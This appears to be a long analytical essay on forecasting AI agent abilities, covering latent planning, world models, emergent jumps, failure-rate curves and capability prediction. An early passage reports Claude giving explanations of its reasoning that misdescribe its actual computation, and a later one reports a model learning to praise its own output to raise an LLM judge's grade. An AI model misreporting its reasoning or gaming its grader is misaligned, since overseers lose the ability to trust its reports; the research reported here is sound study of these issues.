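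GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to reconcile with this view. It scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none" and OpenAI's context management switched on. If that setting turns off written reasoning, Astra can play unfamiliar, many-turn games with almost no written reasoning. But Astra could still write notes, and each turn gave it new text to work from, so the score doesn't show how much it relied on latent planning and how much on written memory.

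A model's reasoning text can also misdescribe how it reached an answer. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked for its method, the model described carrying the one, as taught in schools. Anthropic also reports that Claude sometimes described calculating the cosine of a large number when the researchers found no trace of any calculation. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

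These cases are a serious warning to anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that long tasks depend on latent planning. Adding two numbers is short enough for a model to do without writing out the steps. In the cosine example, the model apparently didn't do the calculation in its activations either. Written steps can help a model even if they describe its computation badly, because it can use them when generating every later token.

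Agents most likely use both latent computation and written text to plan. Latent computation determines the next few words, including the words of the plan, and the written text keeps the plan available over hours of work. A direct test would stop an agent from writing reasoning or notes and measure how long a task it could still complete. If that length grew as fast as the length of tasks agents can complete with written reasoning and notes, forecasts should give latent planning much more weight than the present evidence supports.

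## Do planning agents need a world model, and do language models have one?

An agent that plans several actions ahead seems to need a world model, meaning some idea of what each action will do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine can do without one because the world is its own best model, so the machine can act, observe the result and act again. Language-model agents do much the same when they read the output of one tool before choosing the next action. If that is enough for long tasks, forecasters can ignore world models. Otherwise, an agent can't become reliable at long tasks in a field until it has learned how that field responds to its actions, and tests of that knowledge might show which abilities will arrive soon.

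### The present state and the effects of actions

Some researchers use "world model" to mean a representation of the environment's current state, without any prediction of how an action would change it. The billing agent could know which files use the shared rounding helper, for example, but be unable to predict how an edit would affect them. Researchers can give an agent one ability without the other. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents that could ask what was probably true at the moment but could not simulate an action.

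Predicting what usually happens next also differs from predicting the effects of an action. A model trained on many server logs may predict that a certain warning usually comes before a crash, without being able to predict whether restarting the server would prevent it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes such passive prediction from predicting how an environment responds to an action. Planning requires predicting the effects of actions, because a planner has to compare them. The high scores in Corrêa and colleagues' planning test are weak evidence that models have learned to do this, since the prompt described the effects of every action.

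### A proof about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent with sufficiently broad abilities must have learned to predict the effects of its actions. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent always sees the complete state and can get from any state to any other.

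The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, either immediately or eventually. A goal of depth n is a series of up to n such subgoals in a fixed order. A goal can also include alternatives, as in the researchers' example of a maintenance robot that can meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of steps or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

The agent can be imperfect, with a failure rate δ measured against the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable chance. If the best possible robot would repair or report the machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

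Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe the choices of such an agent can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.105 at n = 51 and 0.0105 at n = 5,001, so making goals about a hundred times deeper reduces the bound tenfold. The bound can be small even for an agent that often fails. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but the bound at n = 5,001 is still 0.032.

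For a rare event with P = 0.001, however, the bound is 0.0067 when n = 51 and δ = 0.1, almost seven times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the requirement without learning whether a server drops one request in a thousand or none.

### How a choice between two goals reveals a probability

Suppose a download from an unreliable server works with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this probability asks the agent to press button A or button B and then make ten downloads. If the agent presses A, it succeeds if at most r downloads work. If it presses B, it succeeds if more than r work. The observer repeats the offer for r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records only which button the agent presses.

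More than six downloads work with probability 0.65, so a good agent presses B when r = 6. More than seven work with probability 0.38, so it presses A when r = 7. The agent switches at the median number of successes, 7, so the observer concludes that the success rate is about 0.7. More downloads per offer would give a finer estimate, which is why the bound shrinks with n.

An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two chances are close. With δ = 0.1 it still has to choose correctly at both 6 and 7, but with δ = 0.5 it could get either one wrong and switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the observer learns less. The observer can recover all the transition probabilities without access to the agent's activations by repeating the procedure for every state and action.

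Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Why a single tool call needs less

A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, where the next state has to meet the goal. Even if such an agent is perfect, its choices may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. For example, an agent choosing between two servers for one download only has to know which is more reliable. It would make the same choice whether their success rates were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50.

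This helps explain why good tool use is poor evidence of a world model. A model asked about today's weather has to choose a search engine over a calculator, but it doesn't have to predict what the search will return. By contrast, an agent deciding whether to edit the rounding helper now or first list the files that depend on it has to compare where each choice would leave it several steps later.

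The theorem doesn't show that tool users lack a world model. The language model may well have learned one for other reasons, and a single tool call can depend on careful prediction if it makes a payment, for example.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem requires that every state be reachable from every other. This excludes irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a database, whose results an agent most needs to predict. The theorem also assumes that the agent is already competent and doesn't explain how it became so, so a forecaster can't use it to work out when training will produce a world model or how much data that will take. The proof shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not whether the agent uses that information to plan.

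The either-or goals are also a weak point. An agent that presses the right button for every r has in effect passed a test of whether it knows the download rate. Coding benchmarks contain no such tests, so a high score on them doesn't show that an agent meets the theorem's premise.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone can't keep its failure rate within any fixed limit below 100% on goals of every depth. The paper proposes testing one transition at a time, since a whole web task may depend on a single step such as logging in. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, its bound is 0.043 at n = 51, much tighter than 0.105. At n = 5,001 the bound is 0.031, looser than 0.0105, because part of the bound doesn't shrink with depth. The procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check what an agent knows about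 a step whose probability is already known, but it can't uncover an unknown probability.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the original assumptions. The agent may now choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two buttons always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that for deterministic agents the error then falls as log n / n.

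The extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe is less useful than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and an agent with unlimited time can pursue them by moving at random. The agent only has to know at the start which alternative is more likely. If the goals refer to what the agent can observe, the result can fail. A coding agent told to make the tests pass is closer to this second case, because it sees the test results but not every invoice the program will produce.

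### Reading the state of a board

Experiments can test whether trained networks have world models. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), for example, studied Othello-GPT, a network trained on a board game. In such studies, Richens and colleagues explain, researchers use a probe to read the state of the board from the network's activations. They then alter those activations and check whether the network's choices change as if the board itself had changed.

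Success at both steps is good evidence that a network represents the current state and uses it. But planning requires predicting the board after a move the player is only considering, and reading out the current board doesn't test that ability. Richens and colleagues add that because a probe is itself trained, it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the network or partly in the probe.

### Can agents predict the results of their own actions?

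Alibaba's Qwen team tested this kind of prediction in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). They recorded agents at work in seven settings, including terminals, code repositories and phone apps. A model received the history and the agent's next action, and had to write the response that the environment would return. GPT-5.2 graded each of the 2,170 predictions against the real response on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency.

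| Model | Tool calls | Web search | Terminal | Software engineering | All seven settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.90 | 29.30 | 57.51 | 64.55 | 57.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.93 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 56.59 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (larger version) | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 58.71 |

The scores are average grades out of 100, not percentages of correct predictions. The low scores for web search are unsurprising, because a model can't work out what a live search engine will return by reasoning alone. But a planner rarely needs the exact text, and a rough idea of what a search will find is often enough. Claude Opus 4.8 scored lower overall than the older Opus 4.6, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that this ability improves with every release.

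The grading is open to doubt. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found language models unreliable as judges of predicted responses because they could give meaningless ones high scores. During training, the Qwen team's own model learned to praise its output, which raised its grade. Comparing predictions with real responses reduces the problem, but a lead of less than half a point on its developer's own benchmark is weak evidence that the Qwen model is better.

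In a more informative experiment, the team used RL to train a smaller Qwen model to predict the environment's next response without calling any tools. The model then did better as an agent, rising from 33.25% to 39.55% on a test of terminal tasks and from 62.29 to 71.25 on BFCL, even though the training contained no function-calling data. Explicit predictions about terminal tasks in its reasoning text were correct 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%.

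One task was to set up a mailing list on a mail server that kept rejecting the list's address. Before the training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would decide where to send a message and then check whether the recipient existed. It kept changing the routing settings until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, added the address to the table of known recipients and finished the task.

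This is fairly good evidence that better prediction makes agents better. But the team compared the model with an earlier version of itself, not with a model given the same amount of RL on another subject, so some of the gain may come from extra training in careful reasoning.

Even 78.3% accuracy is too low for planning far ahead without checking. If each prediction independently had that chance of being right, ten in a row would all be right only about 9% of the time. *WMLLM* (2026) reports that earlier studies found the same weakness: language models predict well over short horizons but lose consistency over long ones. The environment may also be too large to describe in one prompt, as *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out, so the prediction can miss a relevant file. Brooks's advice to act and look again therefore still makes sense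 where mistakes are easy to undo.

Agents may also ignore good predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine vision-language models try actions in a simulator before taking them. In the game and robot tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Most models still did worse on average when they had access to it, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Some models used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones. Several of the models were old by 2026, and the GPT-5 result suggests that newer ones may make better use of a simulator. But the study shows that an agent can have access to a world model without being able to plan well with it.

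### Can a model learn how the world works from text?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent built around an explicit world model.

A model trained mainly on text may never learn how the physical world behaves, because text leaves out much of what people learn by seeing and handling things. But Zhu notes that text describes many actions and their consequences, and that learning to predict it may teach a model some of those dynamics. The Qwen results support this for terminals and code, where the environment's responses are already text. They provide no evidence about whether a model could predict physical events, such as how a wet plate will slip from a robot's grip.

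Robotics researchers also haven't settled whether agents need a world model. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) examined four benchmarks that test whether a world model's predictions lead to useful action. None of them compared individual abilities under the same conditions between robots that act directly and robots that use a world model.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model, and the researchers think it strengthens the case for building one explicitly. But the theorem applies to any design, so a language model that became competent enough would have a world model without a separate module. The remaining disagreement is about whether training on text and digital tasks can produce that competence at a reasonable cost.

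If text is too poor a source for learning a world model, agents should keep improving at software and office work while robots lag behind. But slow progress in robotics would be only weak evidence that text is inadequate, because physical trials are slow, expensive and hard to reset, which would hold back any method.

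## Are sudden jumps in ability real, or produced by the way ability is measured?

The sudden rise in planning scores between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may partly reflect all-or-nothing scoring, since GPT-4.1 could have come much closer to valid plans than older models and still scored no higher. Researchers have debated since 2022 how many sudden gains can be explained this way. If the scoring rule produces the jump, a forecaster might be able to predict the ability by using a measure that changes more gradually.

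### What the original plots showed

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They said such abilities can't be predicted just by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted models' scores on eight tasks against the computation used to train each model. The models came from five families, and the tasks included arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and the MMLU knowledge test. In each plot, the scores stay near chance over a wide range of computation and then rise well above chance.

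One of the eight was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suggested that its design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters. Abandoning the design because of GPT-3's results would have been a mistake, since it mostly needed more computation.

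The model size at which an ability appears varies, though. On 14 other tasks, GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA scored near chance, while a version of PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better, perhaps because of its training data.

Wei and colleagues also measured loss on the correct answers for six of the tasks. Loss is lower when a model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. Among small models, loss improved with size even while scores stayed flat. The researchers concluded that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual improvement, but that they could not predict from this improvement the size at which scores would start to rise.

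### How a scoring rule can make a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps come largely from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The average score on a test that requires an exact match is pᴸ, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). As p rises steadily, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

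This arithmetic makes GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition look less strange. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting a single digit right under 22%, about 43% and about 93% of the time. The improvement is still large, but the model that scored 8% had clearly made progress already.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric produces the jumps, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scores jumped as the models got larger, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell gradually. With more test questions, the researchers found that even the small models were sometimes right. A model that answers one question in 1,000 correctly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test, so a short test can make it look as if the model can't do the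 task at all.

In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One was exact match, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 30% to 45% earns nothing, while raising it from 45% to 55% earns the full point. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared distance between that probability and 1, improves in both cases. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, the jumps they examined disappeared. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

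This is strong evidence that scoring produces many of the reported jumps, but weaker evidence that the underlying progress is smooth enough to predict. The largest of the four GPT-3 models had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, with no results in between. Counting wrong digits can also misrepresent how close an answer is. If the correct sum is 5,000, an answer of 4,999 has four wrong digits, while 6,000, which is much further off, has only one.

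### A hundred steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's steps as to tokens. If every step must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the agent finishes n steps with probability pⁿ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula to find the number of steps an agent can complete with a chosen probability s, which is H = ln(s) / ln(p).

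| Success on each step | Success on a 100-step task | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

The error rate in each row is a tenth of the rate in the row above. A tester who gave the first agent 1,000 attempts at the 100-step task would most likely see no successes, and might conclude that the second agent had acquired an ability the first lacked.

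Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that small gains on short tests can mean large gains in the length of task an agent can complete. If step accuracy rises from 98.9% to 99.5%, the length of task the agent completes half the time doubles from 64 to 128 steps. On a test of single steps, that increase is so small that the model looks as if it has almost stopped improving.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

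Each of METR's tasks has an estimate of how long it takes a skilled person, though the tasks aren't divided into equal steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the time a skilled person would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task, as S(t) = 2^(−t/T), where t is the length of the task and T is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

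The constant-rate model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given how noisy the data are. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are generally four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while the model predicts about three times. Agents therefore seem to fail more often on short tasks than the model predicts.

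In the model, any failed subtask also makes the whole task fail, although agents can undo a bad edit. METR's researchers read 31 failed runs by an early GPT-4 agent and 32 by a newer AI model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating them. If an agent becomes familiar with a task and corrects early errors, its failure rate should fall as it works.

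In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where S(t) is the chance of not having failed by time t and λ sets the overall time scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the estimate for people was 0.37.

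The choice of curve matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds if the failure rate is constant and about 3 seconds if k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's new one and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain.

But a falling curve doesn't show that the failure rate falls within any one task. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes, and half are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and that each task has a constant failure rate. The combined success rate drops by 28% over the first ten minutes but by only 7% between 100 and 110 minutes, because by then the agent is failing almost all the hard tasks and nearly all its remaining successes are on easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility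 in a footnote in 2025.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that the usual horizon curves can't rule out a failure rate that stays constant or even rises within each task. Repeated runs offer a way to test whether the rate changes. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a 30-minute task twice in a row as to complete a 60-minute task of the same difficulty once. If it falls during a task, the single long run is more likely to succeed, because the agent is less likely to fail in the second half than it would be if it started again.

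Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling rate for any model. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in METR's older data release. In the newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

The test assumes that long tasks have the same mix of difficulty as short ones, and that a short task is like the first part of a longer one. We can't check either assumption with METR's data, and the second is doubtful for software, where a two-hour repair isn't simply two one-hour repairs. The apparent rise could come from errors that build up, or from tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs to do them. Zhao's proof about the curves is more convincing than the estimates,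 and it removes the main support for Ord's revised claim.

Zhao also cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent's failures therefore depend a good deal on the task. Applying a single per-step success rate to every task does not account for this variation.

### When one mistake leads to another

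Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption directly with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time.

The best of these models, Qwen3-32B, still had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy, that chance would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a mix of correct and wrong ones. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

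When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so text length was no longer their main problem. But they were still sensitive to errors inserted into the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a record full of errors with more errors.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers offer two explanations that they could not separate. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to aim for success instead of a likely continuation, or removing their earlier reasoning from the context may have protected them. Either way, a change in training or in the harness can keep the failure rate nearly constant when it would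 otherwise rise with each mistake, and whole-task scores would then jump.

In a second test, the models had to add many numbers in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If steps were independent, those lengths would correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so a difference too small to notice on most benchmarks would explain the fivefold difference in length.

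Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than repairing a billing program, and the scoring gave no credit to a model that later corrected itself. However, the researchers found the same sensitivity to past errors in more realistic tests, including the household game ALFWorld. Recovering from errors counteracts this effect, and Zhu and colleagues' RL-trained agents recovered better than their base models. The formula pⁿ is therefore good for explaining why small improvements matter so much, but poor for predicting how a particular agent will do on a particular job.

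### Jumps that survive a change of measure

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, regardless of size, if they shared an architecture and a source of training text. On certain tasks, performance improved sharply only after the loss fell below a particular value, even when scored on a continuous scale. Since developers can predict loss, they could predict when a model will pass a known threshold. But they can't find the threshold by extrapolating from models that haven't reached it.

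Chance in training can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times with different random seeds, which set a model's starting state and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a method for adding longer numbers and one that had not. The probability of a model being in the successful group rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on the seeds.

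The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also found a real threshold, with very successful models first appearing abruptly when the network had three layers. Most models of that size still failed, so a typical model's score jumped only at a larger size.

Larger language models showed a similar split. Zhao and colleagues made 80 versions of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly resetting the final layers of each and training it further on text that included MMLU questions. Some versions scored near 0%, and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around 25% or higher. The versions that scored near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so the jump reflects how the models answered more than what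 they knew. Companies rarely train a leading model more than once, so nobody knows how much luck contributes to the differences between generations.

Jumps also occur within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tracked the probability that small Pythia models gave to the correct next token, a continuous measure with no pass mark. The probability stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version of the model and the next. In a simpler puzzle, each output digit depended on three of 16 input digits. A network learned the rule for one output digit at a time, and the loss dropped suddenly with each. Many such drops at different times can average out to a smooth overall loss.

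*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) argues that sudden jumps in ability can be predicted, but it made forecasts in advance for only one mechanism, which lets a model continue a sequence it has seen before.

Some abilities arrive late because they need several others at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) studied small image generators that had to combine properties they had learned separately. In its simplified model, each basic skill has a probability p of being learned at each training step, so the chance of having all n skills after t steps is (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ. If p = 1%, the chance of having a single skill reaches 50% after 69 steps. For an ability that needs five skills, the chance of having all five is then 3%, and it reaches 50% after 204 steps.

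Schaeffer and colleagues attributed this same multiplication to scoring, but more lenient scoring wouldn't remove it here. An agent that can find the rounding fault but can't run the tests can't complete a tested repair.

A model's failure to combine skills can be a poor guide to what models of its size could learn. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), models with 7 and 13 billion parameters struggled to use even three language skills in one short paragraph, while GPT-4 could manage five reasonably well. After further training on paragraphs that combined one to three skills, the smaller models became better at combining four or five different skills.

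*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. That seems right, so "emergent" covers at least two kinds of jump, which a forecaster should treat differently. Better measurement can give warning of a jump if the steps were improving all along, but measurements of the final answer may give none if a model suddenly learns a missing mechanism.

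### What the user sees and what a forecaster can use

Gradual improvement in an agent can abruptly change how people use it. Suppose a company wants an agent to repair its billing program, a job that takes 100 steps, and a single wrong step could corrupt the tax reports. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, someone has to fix almost two-thirds of its 100-step jobs. At 99.9%, about one in ten needs fixing, and the company might start to hand over whole jobs. The same applies to a cyberattack that works only if every stage succeeds.

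All-or-nothing scoring suits a company that wants to leave the agent unsupervised. Partial credit is the better measure for a programmer who can spot and fix the last error, because an unfinished repair may already provide most of the value.

A smooth measure would help a forecaster most when the task is familiar and the steps are easy to check. Suppose one model makes a fatal error on 8% of steps and its successor on 4%. Their success rates on a 100-step task are about 0.02% and 1.7%, so both appear to fail. A forecaster who knew the error rates and expected them to halve again would predict 13% for the next model and 37% for the one after. The forecaster would still have to guess when those models will arrive. Small mistakes in the predicted error rate also matter, because if the next model's rate were 1.5% or 2.5% instead of 2%, its score would be 22% or 8%.

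For most agent work, nobody has a reliable error rate per step. A coding task can usually be done in several acceptable orders, and a wrong edit may do no harm if the agent undoes it. Schaeffer and colleagues also chose their smoother measures after the jumps had been reported, whereas a forecaster has to choose one before a jump to give a useful warning.

Even a good measure of ability can fail to predict the effect of a new way of using a model. Wei and colleagues' plots show that asking for a chain of thought improved answers to mathematical word problems only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. A forecaster who tracked how well smaller models predicted the answers without a chain of thought would probably not have foreseen this improvement.

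## Can an ability be forecast before it appears?

When every model still fails at a task, the scores are all zero and give forecasters no useful trend to extend. Forecasters usually predict a general measure of ability instead, which does have a trend, and then convert it into a score on the task. The conversion works much better once a few models have begun to succeed.

### Two steps and a curve

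In the first step, the forecaster uses the release date, or the computation a developer will spend, to predict pretraining loss or an index such as the ECI. The second step usually relies on an S-shaped curve like those Epoch AI fits to each benchmark, which is flat where a test is too hard or too easy. The formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function, C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test and α is the steepness of the curve. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

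The researchers estimated these values from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Although they used no dates in the calculation, the estimated ability of the best models rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The first step is therefore fairly safe as long as the trend lasts.

The second step is harder. Suppose three models with abilities of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 answer 0, 0 and 2 questions correctly on a new 200-question test. Two quite different curves fit these results.

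| Model's ability | Correct answers | Gentle curve (α = 2) | Steep curve (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 of 200 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 0 of 200 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2.0 | 2 of 200 | 1% | 1% |
| 3.0 | Not yet built | 7% | 36% |
| 3.5 | Not yet built | 17% | 80% |

If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the best model will score 50% in about two years on the steep curve and in just over four on the gentle one. We can't tell from the three known scores which curve is right. A fourth model with an ability of 2.5 would help a good deal, because it should get about 5 answers right on the gentle curve and about 14 on the steep one, but by then the ability being forecast will have started to appear.

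Real tests have the same problem. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks in the *Rosetta Stone* data, and the researchers think they probably overestimated the difficulty of those benchmarks. A forecast based on such estimates would predict success later than it actually comes.

### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

A single developer usually releases only three to five sizes of a model, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) therefore combined results from 77 models in 21 families. They found that three underlying scores explained about 97% of the variation in the models' results on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. The first score, a weighted average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% by itself.

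Within each model family, these underlying scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computation, so computation alone predicted scores badly across families.

Ruan and colleagues then fitted S-curves to 47 weaker models, none trained with more computation than the smallest Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate for unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, two of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They published their formulas in May 2024. Four months later they tested the formulas on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and the curves still fitted well. This is better evidence than a good fit to old scores, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted the curves to fit models that had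 not been released.

However, some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance, so the method located the steep part of the curve from the beginning of its rise. This is easier than locating it from scores that are all zero.

The same approach worked for agents. On two collections of agent tasks, Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score from models that did much worse, and found that programming ability mattered a lot. But they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other, so the evidence is three predictions. They also used the stronger models' own results on ordinary tests, so forecasting the agent score of a model that doesn't exist yet would require first forecasting its results on those tests.

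Researchers could also use small models to predict how much chain-of-thought prompting would help larger models with school mathematics. This weakens the claim that the benefit was unforeseeable, though by 2024 researchers already knew which prompting method to test.

### Training a small model on the task

The pretraining-loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found for some abilities are hard to locate in advance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a partial solution in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned weak models by training them further on examples of the task. These models began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and the more examples they were trained on, the higher the loss at which they began to succeed.

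A forecaster can therefore measure the starting point for several amounts of training data and extend the pattern down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. Suppose a model starts to succeed at a loss of 2.1 after training on 4,000 examples, at 2.0 after 1,000 and at 1.9 after 250. Each fourfold cut in data lowers the starting point by 0.1. Extending this to five examples gives a loss of about 1.6, and the developer can estimate how much computation a model needs to get there. The formula that Snell and colleagues used is more flexible:

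E(D) = k(log D)ᵃ + c

E is the loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of examples, and k, a and c are values fitted to the data.

They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models. Using only saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model, which had near-trivial scores, they predicted when the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models would start to succeed. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the later versions of the small model to see how early they could make a prediction.

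| Task | Extra computation needed before the ability appeared |
|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

These are real predictions based on models that had barely begun to succeed, so they are the best evidence here that an ability can be forecast before it appears. But they cover a short range. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted scores over a much larger range, a thousandfold increase in computation, but for an ability that smaller models already showed.

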